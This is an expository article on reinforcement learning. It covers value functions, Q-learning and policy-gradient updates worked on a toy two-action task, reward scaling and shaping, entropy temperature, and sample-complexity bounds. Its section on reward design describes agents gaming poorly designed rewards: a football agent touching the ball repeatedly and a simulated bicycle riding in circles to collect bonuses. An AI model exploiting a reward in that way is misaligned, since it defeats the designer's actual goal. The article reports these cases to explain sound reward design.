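# Reward scale and design in reinforcement learning, and whether reward alone explains motivation

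## Reward, value and error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists games, robotics, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the method's uses. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn. Because the reward alone specifies the task, engineers care how large it is, how often it comes and whether it includes an added constant. Philosophers and psychologists ask the broader question of whether any such number could explain what motivates an animal, a person or a trained machine.

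### Reward, return and value

At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment (such as the position of a car or the condition of a patient), takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This model is called a Markov decision process. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, written π, which may involve chance.

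The agent's task is to make the return large, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours early rewards. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts as 0.86. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the return reaches, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no return in their theory can exceed the effective horizon. This scaling is a choice of units, and several of the errors discussed below are in the same units.

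A value function gives the expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Reward and value can easily differ. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is not rewarding but has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is.

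The values of the best policy, marked with a star, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over the possible next states. The value of an action is therefore its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any set of estimates gives new estimates whose largest error is at most γ times the previous largest error, and most value-based algorithms rely on this.

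### A choice between 1 now and 2 later

In a task with a single choice, for example, action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives 0 and leads to a middle state, where the only action gives 2 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives a value of 2 for the middle state, 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for B, and 1 for A. B is better by 0.8, which is the action gap. If γ is below 0.5, B's value falls below 1 and A becomes the better action. Murphy therefore treats the discount factor, like the reward, as something the designer must choose to fit the desired behaviour.

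An agent that knew the rewards and transitions could solve the equation directly. A learning agent has only samples. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates and moves one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received for taking a in s, and s′ is the state it has reached. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the entry moves. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value. If s′ ends the episode, its value counts as 0.

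Suppose the entry for the middle state is already at its true value of 2, the entry for B is 0, and η = 0.5. The agent takes B. The temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, so the entry for B rises to 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, half its true value.

The agent takes longer when its table starts at zero, because the middle state must acquire a value before B can. On the first try of B, the temporal-difference error in the start state is 0, and only the middle entry changes, to 1. The next three tries raise the entry for B to 0.45, 0.9 and about 1.24, so it first passes 1, the true value of A, on the fourth try. Murphy shows value spreading backward in the same way along a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 at the end and a learning rate of 1. The first episode sets the last cell to 1, the second sets the cell before it to 0.9, and the third sets the first cell to 0.81.

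The agent must also try B. If it always picks the highest entry and begins with A, the entry for A rises to 0.5 and the agent never tries B. Q-learning therefore usually includes some exploration, such as taking a random action on a small fraction of steps.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ (theta), typically the weights of a neural network, and after each episode the algorithm known as REINFORCE changes them:

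θ ← θ + η Σ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of the episode, starting from t = 0. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the action taken more probable. The baseline b(sₜ) may depend on the state but not on the action. The update makes the action more probable if the return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

In the A/B task, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of B through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that probability is one half. Without a baseline, and leaving out the factor η, an episode through B moves θ by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 towards B, and an episode through A moves it by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 towards A. The algorithm strengthens whichever action the agent has just taken, so θ moves towards B only on average, by 0.2 per episode. With a baseline of 1.4, the average return of this policy, θ moves by 0.2 towards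 B in every episode, whichever action the agent takes.

### What "learning error" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for several quantities, and these do not have to rise and fall together.

Value error is the gap between an estimated value and the true one. This is the most natural meaning of "error" but the hardest to observe, since nobody knows the true values outside small examples. Practitioners therefore watch the temporal-difference error, which they can compute from the data. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the average of this error, called the Bellman error, is a poor proxy for value error. The temporal-difference error compares two estimates, so when both are wrong in the same direction, their errors can cancel. If an agent in the A/B task values the middle state at 3 and B at 2.7, the temporal-difference error on taking B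 is 0, although the estimate for B is 0.9 too high.

The cancellation is severe over long horizons. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every correct estimate produces a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)c. At γ = 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high therefore have the same Bellman error as estimates that miss by 1 in random directions. Fujimoto and colleagues also saw the effect on standard benchmarks. Even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated, minimising Bellman error directly gave the lowest Bellman error but a higher value error than repeatedly fitting estimates to a fixed target. Missing data can make the mismatch worse. If the data omit a step that the policy may later take, estimates can satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly on every recorded step and still be arbitrarily wrong on those steps.

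Policy loss is the return the agent gives up by following its learned policy instead of the best one. Choosing A gives a policy loss of 0.8, whatever the table contains. In 1994, Singh and Yee proved an upper bound on this loss for an agent that looks one step ahead and uses estimated state values for what follows. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sketches the argument. If L is the largest loss, misjudging the next states adds at most 2γε to the loss from the current choice, and later errors add at most γL. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) obtains the same factor, 2γ/(1 − γ), for risk-sensitive agents. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 198, so the survey reports that a value error of 1% can produce a policy loss of up to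 198%.

The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses are often far below it. In the A/B task, an agent that looks one step ahead switches to A once it values the middle state below about 1.11, an error of 0.89. For that error, the bound allows a loss of 16, but the actual loss is 0.8. The bound is much larger because it also covers tasks in which the agent repeats its mistake at every step, while in this task it can go wrong only once.

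Chen and colleagues measure how much data an agent needs by sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that brings the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. That number depends on which error is measured. The agent that began with a table of zeros needed four tries before its estimate for B passed 1, which was enough to prefer B, but the estimate was still 0.56 too low. For agents that learn while they act, researchers also measure regret, the reward lost while learning compared with following the best policy from the start.

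How loosely value error and policy loss are tied shows up when different estimates stand in the table for the start state:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest value error | Action chosen | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 11 | 11.8 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.45 | A | 0.8 |

The errors of 10 leave the ranking unchanged because they are equal, while the errors of 0.45 reverse it because they point in opposite directions and together exceed the gap of 0.8. If both errors stayed below 0.4, the agent could not choose the wrong action. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses a general form of this rule, in which a disturbance can change the preferred action only in states where the action gap is at most twice the size of the disturbance. The effect of an error on behaviour therefore depends on its size relative to the gap, so a figure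 for value error alone is hard to interpret.

According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a wide gap makes confusing the actions less likely but increases the loss when it happens. If the delayed reward in the example were 1.12 instead of 2, B would be worth 1.008, and a little noise could flip the choice, losing 0.008 in value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reports that noise hurts the policy most when it is about as large as the gap and neither is small, though errors that spread from state to state can make even a clearly inferior action look best. In the experiments of *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), agents with approximate values performed significantly better with modified update rules that widen the gap.

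### Three jobs of reward

So far, this section has treated the reward as given. In practice somebody has to write it, and the same number may then be used to express the designer's objective, to train the agent, and to represent what the agent wants.

Haas describes the reward as the researcher's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave the agent to work out how. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer, who has the goal, from the agent, which receives the reward signal.

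The designer can also write down the wrong reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes a reward function that represents the designer's real preferences from the proxy that the agent optimises. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted using the situations the designer had in mind.

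A reward of 1 for winning a long game and 0 for everything else can describe the goal exactly but give the agent nothing to learn from until it wins by luck. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which a teacher replaces the original reward with one designed to speed up learning. In the A/B task, the teacher could give a reward of 1.8 as soon as the agent takes B and nothing afterwards. Each action's return from the start state stays the same, but if all estimates start at zero, the estimate for B now passes 1 after two tries instead of four.

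Less careful reward substitutions change the task. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *MLREF* (2026) defines the design problem as finding the training reward whose resulting policy scores best on a separate fitness function. The definition does not require the two functions to resemble each other.

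The update rules do not establish whether the trained agent wants reward. In both rules, the reward helps determine the size and direction of a change to the table or the parameters. Once training stops, the agent can keep choosing B without receiving any reward. A Q-learning agent stores predictions of reward, but the policy-gradient agent in the A/B task stores only one parameter, which determines a probability and does not record the reward values 1 and 2.

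The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. De Font Reaulx describes two requirements, in tension with each other, for whatever plays the role of reward in natural agents such as people. It should be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, and it should also be something a person is trying to achieve.

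The source of reward depends on the kind of agent. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. Haas, following the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, notes that an animal has no designer to give it points. When it tastes an apple, something in the animal has to turn that taste into a reward.

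## Which changes to the reward leave the best policy unchanged

The designer of a reward function has to choose its unit and zero point, and often adds extra reward to guide the agent. Several of these choices don't change which policy is best, but they can still change how the agent behaves while it learns.

### Multiplying every reward by a positive constant

If the designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, each term of the return is multiplied by c, and so is every policy's expected return. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. In the A/B task, A is worth c and B is worth 1.8c, so B remains the better action at any scale. The constant must be positive because multiplying by −1 would make the worst policy the best.

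For Q-learning with a table, a stronger result holds. Take two agents with the same learning rate, the same random numbers and tables full of zeros, and give the second agent c times the rewards of the first. The second table is then exactly c times the first at every moment. This is true at the start, because c × 0 = 0. Suppose it is true before some step. The same action has the highest entry in both tables, so both agents act alike and reach the same next state. The second agent's new entry is

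cQ(s, a) + η [ cr + γ max cQ(s′, a′) − cQ(s, a) ] = c { Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] }

which is c times the first agent's new entry. By induction the relation holds for ever, and the greedy choices of the two agents never differ. With c = 10, the first four tries of B bring its entry to 0, 4.5, 9 and about 12.4. It passes 10, the new true value of A, on the fourth try, as before.

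The proof depends on every entry starting at zero. Suppose instead that every entry starts at 2 and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, beginning with A. At the original scale, the first try of A lowers its entry to 1.5. The agent then switches to B, whose entry falls to 1.9 and settles towards 1.8, so the agent never returns to A. At ten times the scale, the first try of A raises its entry from 2 to 6. The entry for B is still 2, so the agent keeps choosing A and never discovers that B is worth 18 and is still the best action.

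An initial value of 2 is optimistic when the reward for A is 1 and pessimistic when it is 10. Multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the initial values by c, so a designer who multiplies both by c keeps the behaviour exactly the same.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant b to every reward does not change the best policy when the interaction never ends. Every policy then collects the same extra amount, b + γb + γ²b + …, which sums to b/(1 − γ). In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive that, for an agent that learns from recorded data, changing the rewards from r to cr + b changes the values from Q to cQ + b/(1 − γ). They assume that the task has no true end, and they do not count a recording that stops because time has run out as an end. The agent still has to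 learn the added amount, which can cause problems of its own.

Adding a constant b to every reward can change the best policy when episodes end, because it adds b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an n-step episode, and that amount depends on n. In the A/B task at γ = 0.9, A takes one step and gains b, while B takes two and gains 1.9b. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore makes A worth 0 and B worth −1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = −0.1, so A becomes the better action. This reversal happens for any b below about −0.89.

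Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favours long episodes. Suppose an agent can collect a final reward of 1 at once or delay it indefinitely, and the designer adds 0.2 to every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing at once is worth 1.2 and never finishing is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Designers often penalize each step on purpose to make the agent hurry. The penalty is then part of the objective, and its size sets how much each step of delay matters. If the constant is only meant to shift the zero point, the designer can keep the best policy unchanged by continuing to apply the constant after the episode ends. In the A/B task, an endless penalty of 1 per step adds up to 10, so A is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and B is worth 1.8 − 10 = −8.2, which restores the gap of 0.8 between them.

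### Potential-based shaping

A bonus that depends on the state is more useful than a constant one, but easier to get wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a bicycle that travels along a row of positions to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any step that doesn't reach it gives −1. If each step toward the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the pair gives 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever then gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

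Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved off again, so it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen).

The remedy is to take back on the return journey whatever the outward journey paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and add this reward to every step:

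F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that a policy is best under the shaped reward r + F exactly when it is best under r. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the transformation method.

A short proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode of n steps, each with its discount. The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

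γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0. If the task does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, which also removes that term. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no action can change the starting state. Every policy's value in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the differences between policies, including each policy's gap from the best, stay the same.

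In the A/B task, let the potential be 1 in the start state, 2 in the middle state and 0 at the end. Action A now gives a reward of 1 + (0 − 1) = 0. Action B gives 0 + (0.9 × 2 − 1) = 0.8 on its first step and 2 + (0 − 2) = 0 on its second. So A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.8. Both values are lower by 1, the potential of the start state.

Klassen points out that if the potential equals the true value of each state, the best action is worth 0 everywhere. In this example, those values are 1.8 and 2. A table of zeros is then already correct for the best action, and the agent only has to learn that A is worth −0.8. In practice, the designer has to use a rough estimate of the values. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the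 total reward the agent would receive on the way there.

To guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops, including a state where it stops only because the designer limited the number of steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the potential of the preceding state, which is the same for both, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the first for any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, despite its lower original reward. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but that also fails because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier, between the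 states that lead to the two endings.

The same condition explains why adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. A potential of 10 in every state gives F = 9 − 10 = −1 on each step, which is the penalty that reversed the choice between A and B. If the potential is 0 at the end, F is −10 on the last step instead of −1. This equals the discounted total of a −1 penalty that continues forever from that step, so the values return to −9 and −8.2.

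Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without the form of F can change the best policy unless the designer knows something about the task. For example, raising the reward in the middle state from 2 to 20 is neither scaling nor shaping, yet B stays the best action. This change is safe only because the designer knows that B always reaches the middle state. If B reached it only one time in ten and otherwise ended the episode with nothing, B would be worth 0.18 under the original reward, and A would be better. With 20 in the middle state, B would be worth 1.8 and would become the best action. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of partial knowledge about how actions lead to states.

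For a single, fully known task, the set of harmless changes is much larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe it exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A new reward keeps the same best policies if its Bellman equation gives the same optimal actions in every state, even if the values change. They also caution that learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so a designer may want to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve that ranking, but changing the 2 to a 20 might not.

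Murphy mentions an extension in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The agent then has to add the potentials back to the shaped values before it compares actions. If the potential in the start state is 0 for A and 1 for B, and 0 everywhere else, the shaped values are 1 for A and 0.8 for B. A greedy agent that compares these picks A, but adding the potentials back gives 1 for A and 1.8 for B, so B is better.

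### Shaping as a choice of initial values

For an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives the shaping reward, while the second instead starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

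The proof is an induction like the one for scaling. Both agents' temporal-difference errors contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the shaping reward for the first agent and from the table entries for s′ and s for the second. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Both agents behave the same under any rule that depends only on differences between entries, such as greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, or the softmax rule described below.

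With the potentials of 1 and 2 from the example, the unshaped agent starts with entries of 1 for both A and B and 2 for the middle state. Trying B once raises B's entry by 0.5 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.4, to 1.4. The shaped agent starts with entries of 0, and trying B once also raises B's entry by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent stores its values in a table may as well set the initial values and leave the reward alone. A potential, like the initial values, is in units of reward, so a designer who multiplies the original rewards by 10 but forgets to rescale the potential makes the same mistake as the one who forgot to rescale the initial values of 2. The best policy stays the same, but the agent may take a different route to it or, without enough exploration, never reach it.

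### Where the scale of the reward does matter

Reward scale does not matter in tabular Q-learning because every term in the update is in units of reward. It starts to matter once something in the agent or its objective has a fixed size that does not change with the reward.

The learning rate of a policy-gradient agent is one example. In the A/B task without a baseline, multiplying the rewards by ten increases the steps in the parameter θ from 0.9 to 9 towards B and from 0.5 to 5 towards A. Starting from even odds, one episode through B would then raise the probability of B to 99.99%, and one through A would cut it to 0.7%. Because θ is not measured in units of reward, the learning rate has to be divided by ten to keep the behaviour the same.

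Softmax choice is another. An agent that uses it takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the agent nearly greedy, and a high one makes it nearly random. With correct values in the A/B task and rewards multiplied by c, the probability of B is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8c/T))

In a softmax policy, the reward scale c and the temperature T appear only as the ratio c/T, so multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves softmax policies unchanged, but that scaling in general does not.

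Here the temperature affects how the agent acts on its values, and B is still the better action. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the temperature is part of the objective. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards plus the temperature α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Dividing this objective by α doesn't change the best policy, but it scales the rewards by 1/α and leaves the entropy term without a coefficient. The reward scale therefore acts as an inverse temperature. For the A/B task with α = 1, the best policy under this objective chooses B 69% of the time, and further training would not make it choose B more often.

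On a simulated walking task, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the policy stayed almost uniform when rewards were small and failed to exploit them. With large rewards, the agent learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck for lack of exploration. They reported that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. Later versions of the method adjust the temperature during training. The controller in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), for instance, learns it by gradient descent from a target entropy. An adaptive temperature can rise with the rewards and cancel the change of scale.

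The entropy bonus is one member of a family. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (2023) writes the general objective as the reward plus a weighted extra term, where the weight sets how much that term counts against the reward. The extra term may also be a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the penalty is the usual measure of divergence between the two policies, with a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^Q and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy takes B only 10% of the time:

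| Reward scale | Probability of B, softmax or entropy bonus | Probability of B, penalty for leaving the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At the smallest scale the agent does little more than copy the reference policy, and at the largest it all but ignores it.

Rescaling rewards can also change the best policy when an agent is risk-averse. If the middle state gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal chance instead of a certain 2, an ordinary agent is indifferent to the change because the average is the same. A risk-averse agent might instead judge a random return G by −log E[e^(−G)], which gives bad outcomes extra weight. B is then worth about 0.67 and A is worth 1, so the agent takes A. If the designer divides all rewards by 10, the agent takes B, which is now worth about 0.16 compared with 0.1 for A, because this measure is almost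 neutral towards risk when rewards are small.

Scale can also matter between agents. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study agents that pay each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better by cooperating. Here, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. In one existing method, the players exchange tokens of a fixed size, which must be at least 1 for these payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 preserves the dilemma but raises the required token to 10, so a token of 1 no longer secures cooperation. Altmann and colleagues instead calculate the payments from differences between the players' own rewards, so the payments grow with the payoffs and stay the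 same when a constant is added to everyone's reward.

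## What theory says about reward size and learning error

A tabular Q-learning agent behaves the same at every reward scale if its initial values scale with the rewards. Most theorems about how much data such an agent needs still include the largest possible reward, because they measure error in units of reward. An error of 10 is large when rewards go up to 1 but small when they go up to 1,000.

### Why the reward range appears in the bounds

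If every reward lies between 0 and R, the return is at most R times the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 10 therefore give values up to 100.

An agent that learns from samples has to average out chance, and it needs more samples when they vary more widely. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this. Take n independent samples from a range of width B. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average differs from the true mean by at most

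B √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

Solving for n gives a number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε:

n = (B/ε)² × log(2/δ) / 2

At 95% confidence, this comes to 185 samples for a range of 1 and an error of 0.1. Raising the range to 10 increases the number to 18,445 if the error stays at 0.1, but leaves it at 185 if the error also rises to 1. Multiplying rewards by ten therefore requires a hundred times as much data for the same absolute error, but no more data for the same relative error.

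Chen and colleagues apply the inequality to the value of the next state, which is the random part of a Q-learning update. Since that value can be as large as R/(1 − γ), the bounds depend on both the reward and the discount factor.

For an agent that only has to choose well, relative error is a better measure than absolute error when rewards are rescaled. Multiplying the rewards in the A/B task by ten raises the action gap from 0.8 to 8, so an error of 1 is as harmless as an error of 0.1 was. Absolute error matters when something outside the agent fixes the unit. For example, if the rewards are in euros and a manager uses the values to forecast profit, a business with rewards ten times as large needs a hundred times the data to keep the forecast accurate to the same number of euros.

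### Tight results for learning with a table

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how the data requirement grows for an agent with a simulator, which supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Q-learning brings every entry of its table within ε of the true value after a number of samples of order

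|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Temporal-difference learning, which only evaluates a fixed policy, needs a number of order

|S| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Earlier analyses of both methods gave a fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). The new powers cannot be improved. No method of evaluating a policy can improve on the second formula in the worst case, and Li and colleagues constructed a task with four states and two actions on which Q-learning does no better than the fourth power. For rewards up to R, ε becomes ε/R, which multiplies both formulas by R².

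A rough calculation shows where such powers come from. An average of n sampled next values is off by about 1/((1 − γ)√n). This error recurs at every step, and its discounted sum adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Setting the result equal to ε gives n of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

For temporal-difference learning, this is one power of 1/(1 − γ) too many. The calculation treats the next value as if it varied over its whole range at every step, but the return must stay between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so large surprises cannot occur at every step. Chen and colleagues show that using variances instead of ranges removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), which lowers the power from four to three for temporal-difference learning and from five to four for Q-learning.

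### Why Q-learning needs more data than policy evaluation

The remaining difference between the two methods comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. Although each estimate is right on average, the larger of the two is 1 too high three times out of four and 1 too low once in four, so it is 0.5 too high on average.

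If both actions lead back to the same state, this overestimate compounds because the inflated maximum becomes part of the next target. As long as the noise stays this large, the bias b settles where b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. A lower learning rate reduces the noise, and therefore the bias, but slows learning.

Li and colleagues' task relies on this effect. In one state, two identical actions each give a reward of 1. After either action, the agent stays in that state with probability about 0.96 (at γ = 0.9) and otherwise moves to a state that gives no reward from then on. A second state works the same way but offers only one action. If the learning rate is very low, the estimate for the second state is still far from its true value when the data run out. If the rate is very high, the estimate keeps fluctuating. Rates in between work best, but the overestimate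 in the two-action state still keeps the error high.

Other methods avoid the extra factor. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study an agent that counts how often each action led to each state, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the Bellman equation for the resulting model. It needs on the order of |S||A| log(|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. They also prove that no method can improve on this if it fixes in advance how often it samples each action. However, the agent needs more memory because it has to store a whole model instead of one number per state and action.

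Zurek and Chen give an explicit constant, so the number of samples their guarantee requires can be calculated for a small task. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, it requires about 16 million samples of every action in every state. Worst-case guarantees like this are useful for comparing growth rates, but they are a poor guide to how much data a particular task needs.

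### A longer horizon at fixed absolute and fixed relative error

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 10 to 100 steps. If the permitted error stays the same in units of reward, Q-learning needs 10⁴ = 10,000 times as many samples. But the largest possible value has also risen from 10 to 100. If the permitted error is a fixed fraction x of that value, then ε = x/(1 − γ), and the formula becomes

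|S||A| / ((1 − γ)² x²)

which grows by a factor of only 100.

| Method | Extra data at fixed absolute error | Extra data at fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| Temporal-difference evaluation | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| Estimating a model and solving it | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The original Q-learning bound had this form only for errors up to 1, which is 1% of the largest value at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues later extended it to all errors up to 1/(1 − γ), so the right-hand column also holds for less accurate estimates.

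Choosing between the two columns is harder than it was for reward scale, because multiplying the rewards always multiplies the action gaps, but lengthening the horizon may not change them. Suppose a wrong choice loses 0.8 of reward once and changes nothing afterward. The gap is 0.8 at either discount factor, while an error of 5% of the largest value grows from 0.5 to 5. To choose correctly, the agent needs a fixed absolute error, so the column with the larger factor applies. If a wrong choice loses some reward at every later step, the gap grows with the horizon, and the column with the smaller factor applies.

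### The error that a constant learning rate leaves behind

Many agents keep the learning rate η constant, which allows them to follow a changing environment. With noisy rewards, their estimates then never settle. The simplest case is an agent that estimates the mean μ of a random reward x with variance σ²:

m ← m + η (x − m)

After each update, the error is (1 − η) times the old error plus η times the deviation of the new sample from μ. The two parts are independent, so their variances add. If v is the variance of the error, then

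v ← (1 − η)² v + η² σ²

The value of v stops changing when it reaches ησ²/(2 − η). At η = 0.1, the typical error (the square root of v) is then 0.23σ, and more samples don't reduce it.

The error floor is proportional to the reward scale, since multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies σ by ten. To restore the floor to its old absolute level, the designer has to lower η from 0.1 to about 0.001. The initial error then takes about 660 samples to halve instead of 7, so learning needs about a hundred times as much data, as in Hoeffding's inequality.

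The floor can affect choices. Suppose the middle state of the A/B task gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal chance, and η = 0.5. In the long run, its estimated value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers A whenever this estimate is below 1.11, so even if it keeps trying B, it wrongly ranks A above B 28% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change that percentage, but lowering the learning rate reduces it.

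For Q-learning with a constant learning rate and rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee by Li and colleagues holds for a rate of order (1 − γ)³ε². To guarantee a tenth of the error ε, the learning rate must therefore be a hundred times smaller.

### Limiting each reward or limiting the total

A similar choice of units affects theories of tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. If each reward can be as large as 1, the return can be as large as H, so longer tasks can have larger returns. To compare short and long tasks fairly, researchers rescale the rewards so that the return never exceeds 1. They either limit each reward to 1/H or require only that rewards are not negative and that their total never exceeds 1.

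Only the second way, which limits the total reward, lets a sparse reward be large enough to matter. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 moves and the only reward comes from winning. If no single reward can exceed 1/H, a win is worth at most 0.001, so an agent that has to come within 0.01 of the best return succeeds without learning anything. If only the total is limited, a win can be worth 1, and the agent has to learn how to win.

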